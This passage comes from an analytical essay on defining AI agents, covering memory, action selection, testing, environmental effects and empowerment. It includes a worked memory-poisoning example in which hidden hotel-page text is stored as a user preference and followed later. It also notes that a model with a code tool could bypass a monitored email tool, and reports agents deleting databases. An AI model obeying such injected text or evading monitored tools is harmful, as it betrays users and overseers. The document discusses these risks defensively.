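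In Hu and colleagues' formal model, a system has one store of memory, which can be a text buffer, a database or a mixture. The system turns new experience into candidate entries, merges or discards entries, and retrieves what the current step needs. Whether the memory is short-term or long-term depends on when the system performs these operations, which is a technical reason not to treat the two as different kinds of thing. A program that retrieves old notes once, at the start of a task, could use the same database as one that consults them at every step.

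The boundary of a session is also somewhat arbitrary, because the software's designer chooses it. A program that works for three days in a single session has no memory across sessions, while a chatbot that saves its user's first name does. Few people would call the chatbot an agent but not the program. It seems better to require only that state last from one step of a task to the next, and to report separately how much longer it lasts. Foster's stricter condition does identify a group of systems with problems of their own, but it is a poor criterion for agents in general.

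### Does it matter that the model is frozen?

Osmond and Jego point out that the model in a standard AI agent product is frozen, so its weights stay fixed while people use it. The product appears to remember because the software either pastes records of earlier interactions into the prompt or searches a database for relevant text and pastes that in. Neither operation changes the model, so neither is learning in the sense used in machine learning. Companies and governments still often describe agents as systems that remember and learn, a description Osmond and Jego call a myth. The government of New South Wales, for example, defines an AI agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning".

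They worry that the mistaken description could mislead regulators. A regulator who believes that an agent evolves by itself might require a new safety assessment each time it "learns", even though, in their words, "the system has not changed at all". Meanwhile, nobody may examine the decisions developers did make, such as what to store, what the search returns and what standing instructions to give the model for using the results.

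The description of the mechanism is right for most current products. The conclusion that the system has not changed doesn't follow, however, because the test for state compares actions and is indifferent to where the memory sits. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, make the distinction explicit in their version of the equations, which they describe as standard:

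*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)

θ is the underlying model, and *m*ₜ is the managed context and any external stores. If θ stays fixed while *m*ₜ changes, the same observation can produce a different action.

In a September 2026 blog post, *Does a line in auto memory steer the next session like CLAUDE.md*, rulestack tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can save notes for later sessions. When these notes contained a one-line fact, a new session applied it at the first attempt in three of four runs. It did so in all four runs when the line was in a file of standing instructions instead, and in none of the four when the line was in neither place. Four runs per condition is very few, but the direction of the effect is what anyone would expect from a program that reads its notes.

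Osmond and Jego also weaken their own conclusion elsewhere. They insist that agency comes from the combination of a model, its surrounding software and the tools it may use, and they criticise regulators for concentrating on the model. If the combination is the right thing to examine, then adding notes changes that combination, even though the model stays the same.

Mintlify, which makes software for writing technical documentation, runs a system that keeps its customers' documentation up to date. *The Harness and Memory Architecture Behind Self-Updating Docs* (Patrick Foster, 2026; not the Foster of the four-component definition) describes two agents that share memory files. The first drafts changes when an event triggers it, such as an alteration to a customer's program. The second reviews logs of past work every day and can rewrite the first agent's triggers, its instructions for particular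 tasks and the shared memory files. These edits do not change any model's weights, yet the first agent may do quite different work the following week. Mintlify says that the share of drafts its own staff accept rose from 70% to 90% after it rebuilt the system, although it changed the surrounding software and infrastructure along with the memory.

State is not the same as learning, if learning means getting better. Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026) reports a study in which some facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The agent with outdated notes would still pass the test for state, which requires only that memory lead to a different action. Osmond and Jego are therefore right to object when a company treats memory as proof of improvement.

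### Agents that run indefinitely

Products that keep state between sessions are now common, and some can also start work without a message from the user. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) reports a resurgence of such systems over the preceding months and attributes it mostly to better judgement in recent models and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost per solved task by 78%, compared with a 40% saving on typical work.

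The name "always-on" describes what the user experiences. The agent is in fact asleep most of the time, and it works in short runs:

1. An event arrives, such as a message, a scheduled time or a signal from another program.
2. The software starts a session and gives the model the event.
3. The ordinary agent loop runs until the task is finished.
4. The run saves information about what happened, and the agent goes back to sleep.

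No model is computing anything between runs. The saved information, the timers and the list of waiting events persist from one run to the next. Anthropic recommends making this list durable because otherwise a crash could lose an event, or two events that arrive together could start competing runs.

OpenClaw is an open-source example that people can run on their own computers. *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* (Foroudian, December 2026) describes it as an assistant that users reach through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. It has durable memory, performs scheduled tasks, runs code and can respond to events on the web.

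Running indefinitely and having state are separate properties. A program that starts every morning with an empty context window, checks a fare and sends an email could run for years without retaining anything from one day to the next. OpenClaw and the systems Anthropic describes have both properties, so what the agent does on its own initiative today can depend on something it read months ago.

Deciding what to save is difficult because the system has to choose before it is clear what future tasks will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

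### What persistence adds to risk

Persistent state lets a mistake or an attack in one run affect later runs. Without it, the effects are usually limited to that run, apart from any damage to the outside world. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text saying that the customer has asked for all future bookings to go to that hotel. A travel agent program reads the page while comparing prices and saves the sentence as a preference. Two months later, the customer asks for a room in another city, the software retrieves the preference, and the model follows it. By then the page may be gone, and nothing in the new request looks suspicious.

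*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, calls this memory poisoning. According to the review, a system may later retrieve the false entry as trusted evidence, and repeated use can reinforce it. If several agents share a memory, the entry can also mislead agents that never encountered the attacker's text.

One defence is to record the source of each memory. In the insurance example, Darapaneni and colleagues allow the assistant to store an employee's stated preference for Telugu, but forbid it to store its own guess that she is junior. The software can enforce this rule only if every entry includes its source and date. If the travel program had recorded sources, it could have traced the "preference" to a hotel's website.

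Persistence also makes an agent harder to supervise and to stop. Foster observes that a continuously operating agent acts between people's checks, so it may have made the decisions behind a problem long before anyone notices. Shutting the agent down may discard useful knowledge and unfinished plans, which gives its owner a reason to hesitate. The agent may also have started other agents, each with its own goals and accumulated context, that keep working after it stops.

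According to Bronsdon, a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents found more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. Baek and colleagues found a similar gap in security testing when they examined 22 studies that had attacked real agents and published materials such as code. Attacks on memory were among the most common, but persistent and long-running threats received less attention. They caution that their findings describe only the studies they selected. A test that clears the memory before each trial would miss the hotel attack, because the harmful booking happens two months after the program reads the page.

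## When does a system select its own actions?

Many engineers now call a system an agent only if it selects its next step while running. Under this definition, a program that carries out the same steps in the same order every time is not an agent, even if it keeps years of records.

### Workflows and agents

The usual source for this distinction is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024. Some of the company's customers used "agent" for fully autonomous systems, while others used it for systems that follow a prescribed procedure. Schluntz and Zhang called all of these "agentic systems" and divided them into workflows and agents. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" determine when the software calls the language model and its tools, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. In a note of the same title,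 Willison praised the post for defining "agent" clearly and keeping to that definition.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) similarly contrasts an agent, which works out its own way of meeting a user's request, with software that keeps to a script. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this distinction to design, advising engineers to start with workflows, which are cheaper and easier to test, and to move to agents only when a task needs them. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes software for modelling debris flows that runs the simulation in a fixed order and uses language models only to prepare the input and process the results.

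By this definition, most of the systems that companies call agents are workflows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed systems, 16 of which used predefined workflows. One system prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, although the model has some freedom within each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its system explore without such constraints, and that system ran in an isolated test environment. Models were weaker in 2025, when the interviews took place, but a paper by Ali and colleagues for a 2027 conference also describes most of the enterprise deployments they saw as workflows with some steps left to a model.

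### The same invoices, processed two ways

Suppose a company wants software to pay its suppliers' invoices. The software has five tools, one for each of these tasks: reading an invoice, looking up the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), looking up the supplier, emailing the supplier, and scheduling a payment.

In the workflow version, a programmer writes three steps: read the invoice, look up the purchase order, schedule the payment. A language model reads the invoice, because invoices come in many layouts, but the code determines what happens next, so every invoice takes the same path. If the programmer added a branch that emails the supplier when the amounts don't match, there would be two paths, and she could list them both.

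The other version gives the model the invoice, all five tools and an instruction to deal with it. The model may make one, two or three calls, each to any of the tools, including one it has already used. There are 5 ways to make one call, 5 × 5 = 25 ways to make two and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to make three, so the number of possible sequences is

5 + 25 + 125 = 155.

The workflow's path is one of the 155 sequences. Some of the others are better for particular invoices. For example, the model might look up the supplier, find that the bank account on the invoice is new, and send an email to ask about it, whereas the workflow would have paid the invoice. But 71 of the sequences include a payment, and in 58 of those the model schedules a payment before it has looked up the purchase order. A good model would rarely do this, but nothing in the software prevents it.

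With *n* tools and up to *L* calls, the number of possible sequences is *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᴸ. Raising the limit from three calls to ten gives the invoice system 12,207,030 possible sequences. A limit of ten is realistic, since 68% of deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the rest ran for longer. The count excludes the details of each call, such as the amount of a payment or the text of an email.

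### What a tester can check before release

A tester can run the workflow on invoices with missing totals, foreign currencies and duplicate numbers. The model may still misread a total, so she has to repeat the reading step many times. But she knows a payment will always follow a lookup.

She has no such assurance about the other version, because she can choose the invoices but not the sequence of calls, which may differ between two runs on the same invoice. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, conclude that nobody can verify the behaviour of such a system at design time, because it has no single behaviour.

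Testers can still estimate how much they have seen. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts a standard measure from software testing, the share of possible paths that the tests have covered. If a diagram fixes the possible steps, testers can list every path up to a given length. For an open-ended system, Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

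total ≈ *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Here *d* is the number of different paths seen so far, *f*₁ is the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If tests of the invoice system produced 40 different paths, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimated total would be 40 + 400/20 = 60, and the tests would have covered about two-thirds of them. The formula does not identify the missing paths. The estimate also applies only to invoices like those in the test, and a fraudster's invoice might lead the system to take a different path.

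One successful run is also weak evidence. In Bhardwaj's example, a system must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 90% of its trials. At the 95% confidence level, 100 trials are inconclusive, and it takes about 200 to show that the system meets the standard. The chance of succeeding every time also falls quickly with repeated use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a system with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

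Testers also have to decide what counts as success. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking the result instead of requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because the model may find an unexpected but correct route. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome. But a test of the result alone would pass an invoice system that paid the right supplier the right amount after emailing the company's bank details to a stranger. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore argues for testing the whole sequence, and describes deciding which sequences are acceptable as an open problem.

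Current practice falls well short of this. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly developers' own tests exercised the code that handles a model's output in ten widely used open-source systems. On average, the tests reached 41% of the branches in that code, the points where a program goes one way or another. They reached 37% across the projects as a whole, so developers weren't neglecting this code in particular. Coverage of the output-handling code was generally better where it dealt with a short list of possible values, such as a check on which tool the model may use, and worse where the model's output was open-ended.

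### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster traces the testing problem to the difference between executing a policy and generating one. A system executes a policy if the rule linking a situation to an action exists before the system meets that situation. His Kubernetes operator and trading system do this, as does a spacecraft too far away for human control that follows a mission plan with contingency branches prepared by engineers. All three can run for a long time without human help, so working unsupervised does not show that a system selects its own actions in Foster's sense.

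Applied to the invoices, his continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generators might look like this:

| Point on Foster's continuum | Invoice system |
|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Always reads, looks up and pays |
| Parameterized policy | Takes the same steps, but adjusts its payment limit to each supplier's record |
| Planner or synthesizer | Searches for a sequence of known actions that ends in "invoice paid" |
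| Open-ended policy generator | Works out what to do from an instruction and whatever it finds |

### Do planners already select their actions?

Classical planners, programs that construct a sequence of actions to reach a goal, are decades older than language models. This complicates Foster's spacecraft example. He acknowledges that Remote Agent, a spacecraft control system from the late 1990s, produced plans in response to its goals and to changing conditions on board. That puts it at the third point on his continuum, well beyond a list of prepared contingencies.

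Foster replies that a planner needs a model of its world before it starts. For the invoices, engineers would have to define the possible states ("invoice read", "order matched", "payment scheduled"), the conditions under which each action is possible, and what each action changes. The planner would then search for a route to the goal, assembling it from the states and actions the engineers had defined. If the supplier replied that half the goods had arrived broken and a credit note was on its way, a planner with no state for damaged goods could not use the message. A language model can read it, work out that it affects the payment, and decide to wait. In Foster's account, the hard part for a planner is searching its model, whereas the newer systems also have to work out what the model should be.

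This is a good reason to distinguish planners from open-ended generators, but planners still select actions. Remote Agent determined its next step while it was running, and its engineers could not have listed every plan in advance. Besides action selection, Foster's definition requires that the system can cope with situations nobody has modelled, and it is clearer to state that requirement separately.

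### Fixed functions and short lists of tools

The objection that a trained language model only executes one enormous policy would mean that hardly any software selects its actions, because any program without random choices, including a planner, is a fixed function of its inputs and stored data. The practical difference between selecting actions and executing a policy is whether an engineer can find out what the system will do in a new situation without running it. She can read the invoice workflow and see that a payment follows the lookup, but she can't tell from billions of weights which of the 155 sequences an unusual invoice will produce. A weakness of this distinction is that it depends partly on what engineers are able to understand. Better methods for reading networks would make the same system look more like one that executes a policy.

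Removing tools narrows a model's choices, but the number of tools is a poor guide to how much choice remains. Without the payment tool, the invoice model has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sequences left, none of which spends money. With one tool and one compulsory call, it has a single sequence, but it may still choose the details. A payment tool with a blank field for the amount leaves far more to the model than one that can pay only the sum on the purchase order. A single tool that runs code may also allow more than five narrow ones. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a model with such a tool could write its own function for sending email and so avoid the monitored one.

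Ordinary permissions either allow payments or forbid them, regardless of what the system did earlier. A separate program that checks the system's earlier actions can be more precise. If it blocks every payment that doesn't follow a purchase-order lookup, it removes the 58 sequences described above and leaves 97. In one of the 97, the system looks up the order and then pays twice, so the program would need another rule to prevent that.

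A model can select an action even when it has only a few options. In what Anthropic calls routing, a model reads a customer's message and sends it to one of several prepared procedures, such as those for refunds or technical support. Anthropic classes this as a workflow, although the model determines the next step once. It also classes the "orchestrator-workers" design as a workflow, although a central model breaks a task into parts that nobody defined beforehand and assigns them to other models. This is hard to reconcile with its description of workflows as following "predefined code paths". A developer gives a tester more useful information by stating which steps the model determines than by calling the system a workflow or an agent.

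### When the model writes the script

Some newer systems generate a procedure and then follow it. InfoQ (2026) describes a Claude Code feature that does this for long tasks, partly to stop the system drifting from its original goal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model writes a script for the task the user describes, and ordinary software then executes it. The documentation distinguishes this from the usual agent loop by "who holds the plan".

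For 500 invoices, the model might write a script that reads each one, looks up the order, pays if the amounts match and lists the exceptions. An accountant could read the script before any money moved. She could also save it and reuse it the next month, when it would differ from a programmer's workflow only in having been written by a model. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with diagrams. The model can retrieve, write, edit or launch a diagram, but once running, the diagram fixes the order of the steps, and the software calls a model only where the diagram includes a model step.

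In both systems, the model selects the procedure first and the software carries it out later. Because the script exists before it runs, a tester can again inspect part of the policy in advance. But scripts in Claude Code can start further model runs, each with its own tools, and the script does not determine what those runs do within a step.

### When a person approves every action

Suppose the accountant must approve each call the invoice model makes. The model proposes an email to the supplier, and she answers yes or no. She can stop any of the 155 sequences, but the model still determines which one is proposed. It selects the actions but needs her approval to carry them out. If it offered her three possible next steps and she picked one, they would share the selection. If she named the tool each time and the model only filled in the details, she would choose the order of the steps.

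In practice her control may be weaker than this suggests. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. The accountant might approve a lookup of the supplier's bank details and, twenty requests later, an email that contains them. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. If she approves everything without reading it, the model's proposals determine what happens, just as they would if her approval weren't required.

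Anthropic's Claude Code has a Plan Mode that shows the user the whole plan and lets her edit it before work begins. She reviews the steps together instead of one at a time, but the plan may not cover everything that comes up. In Anthropic's example, a model is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The model doesn't have the limit, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy.

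Stopping to ask the user is then another action the model selects. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Because the model can choose not to ask, a company that wants a person to see every payment needs software that forces the model to pause.

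## What counts as an effect on the environment?

When a chatbot answers a question with "Paris", it changes the pixels on a screen, adds a line to a company's log and uses some electricity. If changes like these are enough, every program with an output has an effect on its environment, so requiring an effect excludes none of them. A definition that requires an effect therefore has to specify which changes count.

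### The counterfactual test

The least demanding test compares what happens after an action with what would have happened otherwise. An action has an effect if the later environment would probably have been different without it. If *e* is the environment now, *e*′ is the environment at some later time and *a* is the action, the condition is

P(*e*′ | *e*, *a*) ≠ P(*e*′ | *e*, no action).

The test uses probabilities because environments also change by themselves. A supplier who replies to the invoice system's email might have written anyway, so the reply counts as an effect of the email only if the email made it more likely.

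Whether an action counts as having an effect on the environment depends on how much later the tester looks. A week after a program books a flight, somebody has a seat, whereas a search for flights has probably left only a line in a log.

The test can also miss an effect if something else would have produced the same result. Suppose two clean-up programs try to delete the same file at midnight. If either had failed to run, the other would have deleted the file, so by this test neither had an effect, even though the file was deleted. If the definition is based on ability, trying each program alone solves this problem.

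A bigger problem is that almost every system affects its environment in some way. The thermostat, the payroll program that prints payslips and the chatbot that answered "Paris" all do. Definitions therefore add conditions about how long the change lasts, whether a person has to act before it happens, and what tools the system has.

### Changes that last

Bent requires a change to be meaningful, persistent and detectable, but gives no minimum size or duration. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar condition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers systems whose actions can affect "external state", which NIST defines as persistent changes outside the agent system itself. It excludes chatbots and document-search systems that are not set up to act autonomously.

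An effect must occur outside the system, so a program's own notes don't count. As with state, though, the result depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary.

Bent also allows abstract environments, such as a space of mathematical theorems. What would count as a lasting change to such an environment is unclear, because a program that proves a theorem changes what people know without changing which theorems are true.

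How long a change lasts does not determine whether it can be reversed. A calendar entry may stay in place for years, although anyone could delete it in seconds. A false fire alarm stops after a minute, but the people in the building can't get back the hour they lost because of it.

### Changes that need no human step

The condition in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) is "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. It is one of several characteristics that the paper associates with increasing agency. The paper compares two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the document. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the rest, so fewer human decisions come between its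 actions and the finished review.

Because directness is a matter of degree, an accountant who approves every payment unread reduces it very little.

But acting directly on its environment does not by itself make something an agent. A factory robot works on a product without a person in between, yet Chan and colleagues say such robots are autonomous without having agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only what their designers intended.

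### Tools that can write

The easiest condition to check concerns tools. A read tool retrieves information, while a write tool changes something. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes a system for analysing electricity grids, makes the distinction exact. If *s*ₖ is the state of the environment before the *k*th tool call, then

read: *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ

write: *s*ₖ₊₁ ≠ *s*ₖ.

The developers check each tool's label by comparing the state before and after a call, which also exposes hidden side effects. The comparison misses changes that the software doesn't record or that happen after the call ends.

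Ali and colleagues report that a global bank defines agentic AI as systems that invoke other systems "and change their state". They argue that changing the state of other systems separates agentic AI from conversational assistants and makes it riskier, because errors spread into records and later decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues widely used products, likewise requires write access to a computer.

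Action tools, which directly modify something outside the system, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein classified 177,436 publicly available tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The other two categories were perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it. He estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone went on to call a tool.

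Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to label because the same mouse-click tool can open a news article or confirm a payment.

Some developers therefore use more than two labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has four:

- A pure tool computes its result from its inputs alone.
- A read tool looks at something without changing it.
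- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a calendar event.
- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back.

In this scheme, a system may call a destructive tool only after the user confirms the proposal, and the same rule works for a calendar and a shop. MCP has comparable labels, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as hints. Software may run a tool marked as read-only without asking the user, but it should ask before running one marked as destructive.

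A wrong label could let an action through unchecked. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated tools by how reversible their effects were, taking into account the details of each call. The labels supplied with the tools differed from these ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The ratings were a draft, and some of the differences may be due to mistakes in it. A reviewer working with AI approved 148 ratings, and only 75 of those matched the draft.

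They also tested a guard that used the ratings to decide when to stop for approval. They could identify the action responsible in 29 recorded attacks. The guard stopped that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing stopped it in 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

### Four cases

The conditions give different results for four systems.

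| Case | Probably different without it? | Measurable and lasting? | Direct? | Uses a write tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot persuades a user to sell her shares | Yes, if she wouldn't have sold anyway | Yes | No | No |
| A recommender system changes what millions of people watch | Yes | Yes, across many users | Partly | No |
| A program sends a search request | Barely | Usually not | Yes | No |
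| A program deletes a company's database | Yes | Yes, unless someone restores it | Yes | Yes |

**Persuasion.** If a user sells her shares after talking to a chatbot, the sale is a change in the chatbot's environment, because she is outside the chatbot. One conversation cannot show whether she would have sold anyway. Researchers could find out how often the chatbot makes a difference by randomly assigning some people to talk to it and comparing their sales with those of the people who weren't assigned to it.

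The conditions on directness and write tools exclude the sale because the user made it. Stein writes that an agent limited to reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot act itself. Staufer and colleagues similarly write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, while agents can hack a website directly. This distinction is reasonable because a person can refuse advice, and if persuasion counted, a newspaper column would also have the required effect.

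Bent's position is less consistent. She excludes basic chatbots for having no lasting impact, but accepts that a recommender system may have one through its users' patterns of interaction, which also depend on what people choose to do. If users' viewing counts as an effect of the recommender, the sale of shares should count as an effect of the chatbot. A basic chatbot would still fail her requirements for goals and state.

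The bank's definition leaves out persuasion. In their formal model, Ali and colleagues list text and messages to people as actions alongside tool calls, but they describe only tool calls as changing the state of the environment. That is reasonable for a bank tracking changes to its records, but it would omit the effect that matters most to someone studying manipulation.

Suppose a recommender system with 10 million users raises the chance that each of them watches a certain video from 2% to 2.1%. This would be undetectable in any one user's behaviour, but across all users it adds about 10,000 viewers, while chance would usually move the total by only a few hundred. A company can measure the difference by showing the recommendation to a random half of its users.

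The system rearranges the page by itself, but people decide what to watch, so its effect is only partly direct. Chan and colleagues point out that even a simple predictive algorithm can follow an incentive to change its users' interests instead of improving its predictions. For example, a system rewarded for predicting clicks could score better if its users' tastes became narrower and easier to predict. Its effect would then be large and lasting, even though it has no tool that anyone would label "write".

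*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the information an agent has from the changes it has made to the world. Reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page change only the information it has. These requests also use time and computing power, but the paper leaves that out because it doesn't affect what someone would have to undo.

This works for an ordinary search, but a request also sends information out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) includes web requests among the ways an agent can leak private data. If a program puts a customer's card number into the address of a page it requests, whoever runs the site can read the number. The program has only fetched a page, so comparing the customer's files before and after would show no change.

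Deleting a database meets every condition for an effect on the environment. Stein reports that agents in commercial use have deleted live databases by mistake. Li and colleagues write that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but cannot help once an agent has deleted a file, sent an email or made a payment.

The damage may still be temporary. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state, what had changed since, and the restoration method. A company with a backup from five minutes earlier might lose very little. It would be odd if the same deletion counted as an effect only at companies without backups, so a "lasting" change is better understood as one that would remain if nobody intervened.

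Write access is the most practical of these conditions for deciding whether a system can act on its environment, because a tester can check it before the system acts. But it is a poor guide to how much the system changes its environment, as the recommender example shows.

### Empowerment

Existing tests rarely measure the size of an effect either. Under "environmental interaction", Lassiter and Bent list mostly scores for finding a route and calling tools, which measure skill rather than influence. A common navigation score divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken. A robot that travels 10 metres when 8 would have been enough scores 0.8 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. One benchmark for tool use gives credit for correctly making no call.

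A measure of influence comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They were looking for a general way to value a situation by the options it offers, much as players of the board game Othello value having many moves available. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that a system's actions can carry to its own later observations:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *O*).

*A* is a sequence of actions and *O* is what the system observes afterwards. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *O*) is the average number of bits of information that *O* gives about *A*. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including how often to choose each one.

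For example, a machine might have four buttons, each of which reliably lights a lamp of a different colour. If the system presses each button equally often, someone who hasn't seen the lamp has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which button was pressed. Seeing the lamp's colour removes all of it, so the system's empowerment is 2 bits. If the power is off, no button lights a lamp, so looking at the lamps reveals nothing about which button was pressed and empowerment is 0.

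If an agent's actions can produce *N* reliably distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ *N* bits. Unreliable actions reduce this: with two buttons that each light the wrong lamp 10% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

Extra actions don't increase empowerment if they all have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions with identical effects, where empowerment is 0 bits. If one of them starts to do something different, there are two distinguishable outcomes and empowerment rises to 1 bit. Choosing all 100 equally often would carry only about 0.08 bits because the unusual action would rarely come up, so the definition takes the maximum over all the ways of weighting the actions.

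An action's measured effect depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right. The result is the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the reader also notices which hand moved. The sensor's precision also matters. A heater with a range of 16 degrees has a measured effect of 4 bits if the sensor distinguishes whole degrees and about 7.3 bits if it distinguishes tenths.

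Klyubin and colleagues' measure, empowerment, counts only effects that the system itself can perceive, so it can miss harm done by an AI agent. Suppose a program can either keep or delete a database, receives the message "done" in both cases and never looks at the database again. Its empowerment is 0, even though one of its two actions deletes the database. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines empowerment over the state of the environment instead of the system's observations, which would give the program 1 bit.

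However, empowerment measures how many different outcomes a system can produce, regardless of whether they matter to anybody. A program that can keep or delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that can set a decorative lamp to any of 1,024 colours has 10. Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal gains empowerment if it can produce a flash in the dark and see it, whether or not the flash is useful.

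The same problem arises when a person has the influence. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant built to maximise its user's empowerment may choose controls with many settings she has no use for over simpler ones that would let her achieve any goal she might have. A high empowerment score is therefore not evidence of either benefit or harm.

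Empowerment also measures what a system could do. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains that the choice of actions that gives the maximum may not be the one the system makes. Song and colleagues wanted to evaluate actual behaviour, so they dropped the maximum and used the actions that language-model agents took. Their method trains a neural network to judge how well the current situation predicts a later one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The more that knowing the action improves the prediction, the more influence the action had.

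In text versions of two puzzles, where the true values could be calculated directly, the estimates followed them closely. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. In web-browsing and tool-use tasks, agents with higher scores tended to perform better, although the method uses no information about their goals.

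Without the maximum, the measure can miss large effects. If a program always deletes the database in a certain situation, knowing its action adds nothing to the prediction, because the situation is enough to predict the action. The program scores 0 there, even though its effect would be very large under the counterfactual test.

### Ability and authority

Foster leaves authority out of his definition because a system can send payments it isn't authorised to send. Suppose the invoice system's payment tool accepts any amount up to £50,000, but the company's written instructions limit the system to £5,000. A payment of £20,000 would exceed the system's authority, but the money would still leave the account.

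Permission alone does not let a system affect its environment in new ways. A chatbot with no booking tool cannot book a flight, even if a customer authorises it to. A definition that requires an environmental effect should therefore be based on what the system can do, including things it has been told not to do.

Software can bring what a system is able to do closer to what it is allowed to do, as Mastercard's system did in the travel demonstration. If engineers lower the invoice system's payment limit to £5,000, a larger payment becomes impossible as well as forbidden.

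Some limits are harder to build in because authority can depend on the purpose of an action. An assistant may have permission to email a client list about a change of address but not to advertise a friend's business, though both tasks use the same tool and the same addresses. Ordinary access controls check whether an account may send email, and Foster argues that no existing mechanism fully represents permission that depends on the goal. Until one does, the assistant will be able to do more than it is allowed to, and a tester who reads only its instructions will underestimate its abilities.

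## Which systems qualify when the criteria are applied?

All eight systems in the table below are agents under Russell and Norvig's textbook definition. Only the last two are likely to qualify under Foster's definition and the criteria of the 2025 AI Agent Index, though a chatbot with memory may also qualify under Foster's. Bent's definition covers the last two, a robot vacuum cleaner and some recommender systems.

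The thermostat has a single threshold, and the vacuum cleaner keeps a map of the home. The language model answers one prompt and stores nothing. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations but can only write messages. The workflow is the invoice program that always reads, looks up and pays. The recommender picks videos. The coding agent resembles Claude Code, and the personal assistant resembles OpenClaw.

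| System | Russell and Norvig | Bent | Foster | 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes † | Yes † | Probably no | No |
| Single-reply language model | Yes | No † | No † | No |
| Chatbot with memory but no tools | Yes | Probably no | Possibly | No |
| Fixed workflow | Yes | Probably no | No | No |
| Recommender system | Yes † | Some do † | Probably no | No |
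| General-purpose coding agent | Yes | Probably yes | Yes † | Yes † |
| Continuously running personal assistant | Yes | Yes † | Yes † | Probably yes |

A dagger marks a verdict the authors themselves gave on that kind of system or a very similar one. The other 22 verdicts are inferences from their criteria. The last column applies the Index's criteria for agency but not its filters for popularity and ease of use.

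### Why the textbook definition admits everything

Russell and Norvig count displaying something on a screen as an action, along with writing files and sending data over a network. They also accept keyboard input and text output as an environment, so a language model that prints one reply qualifies.

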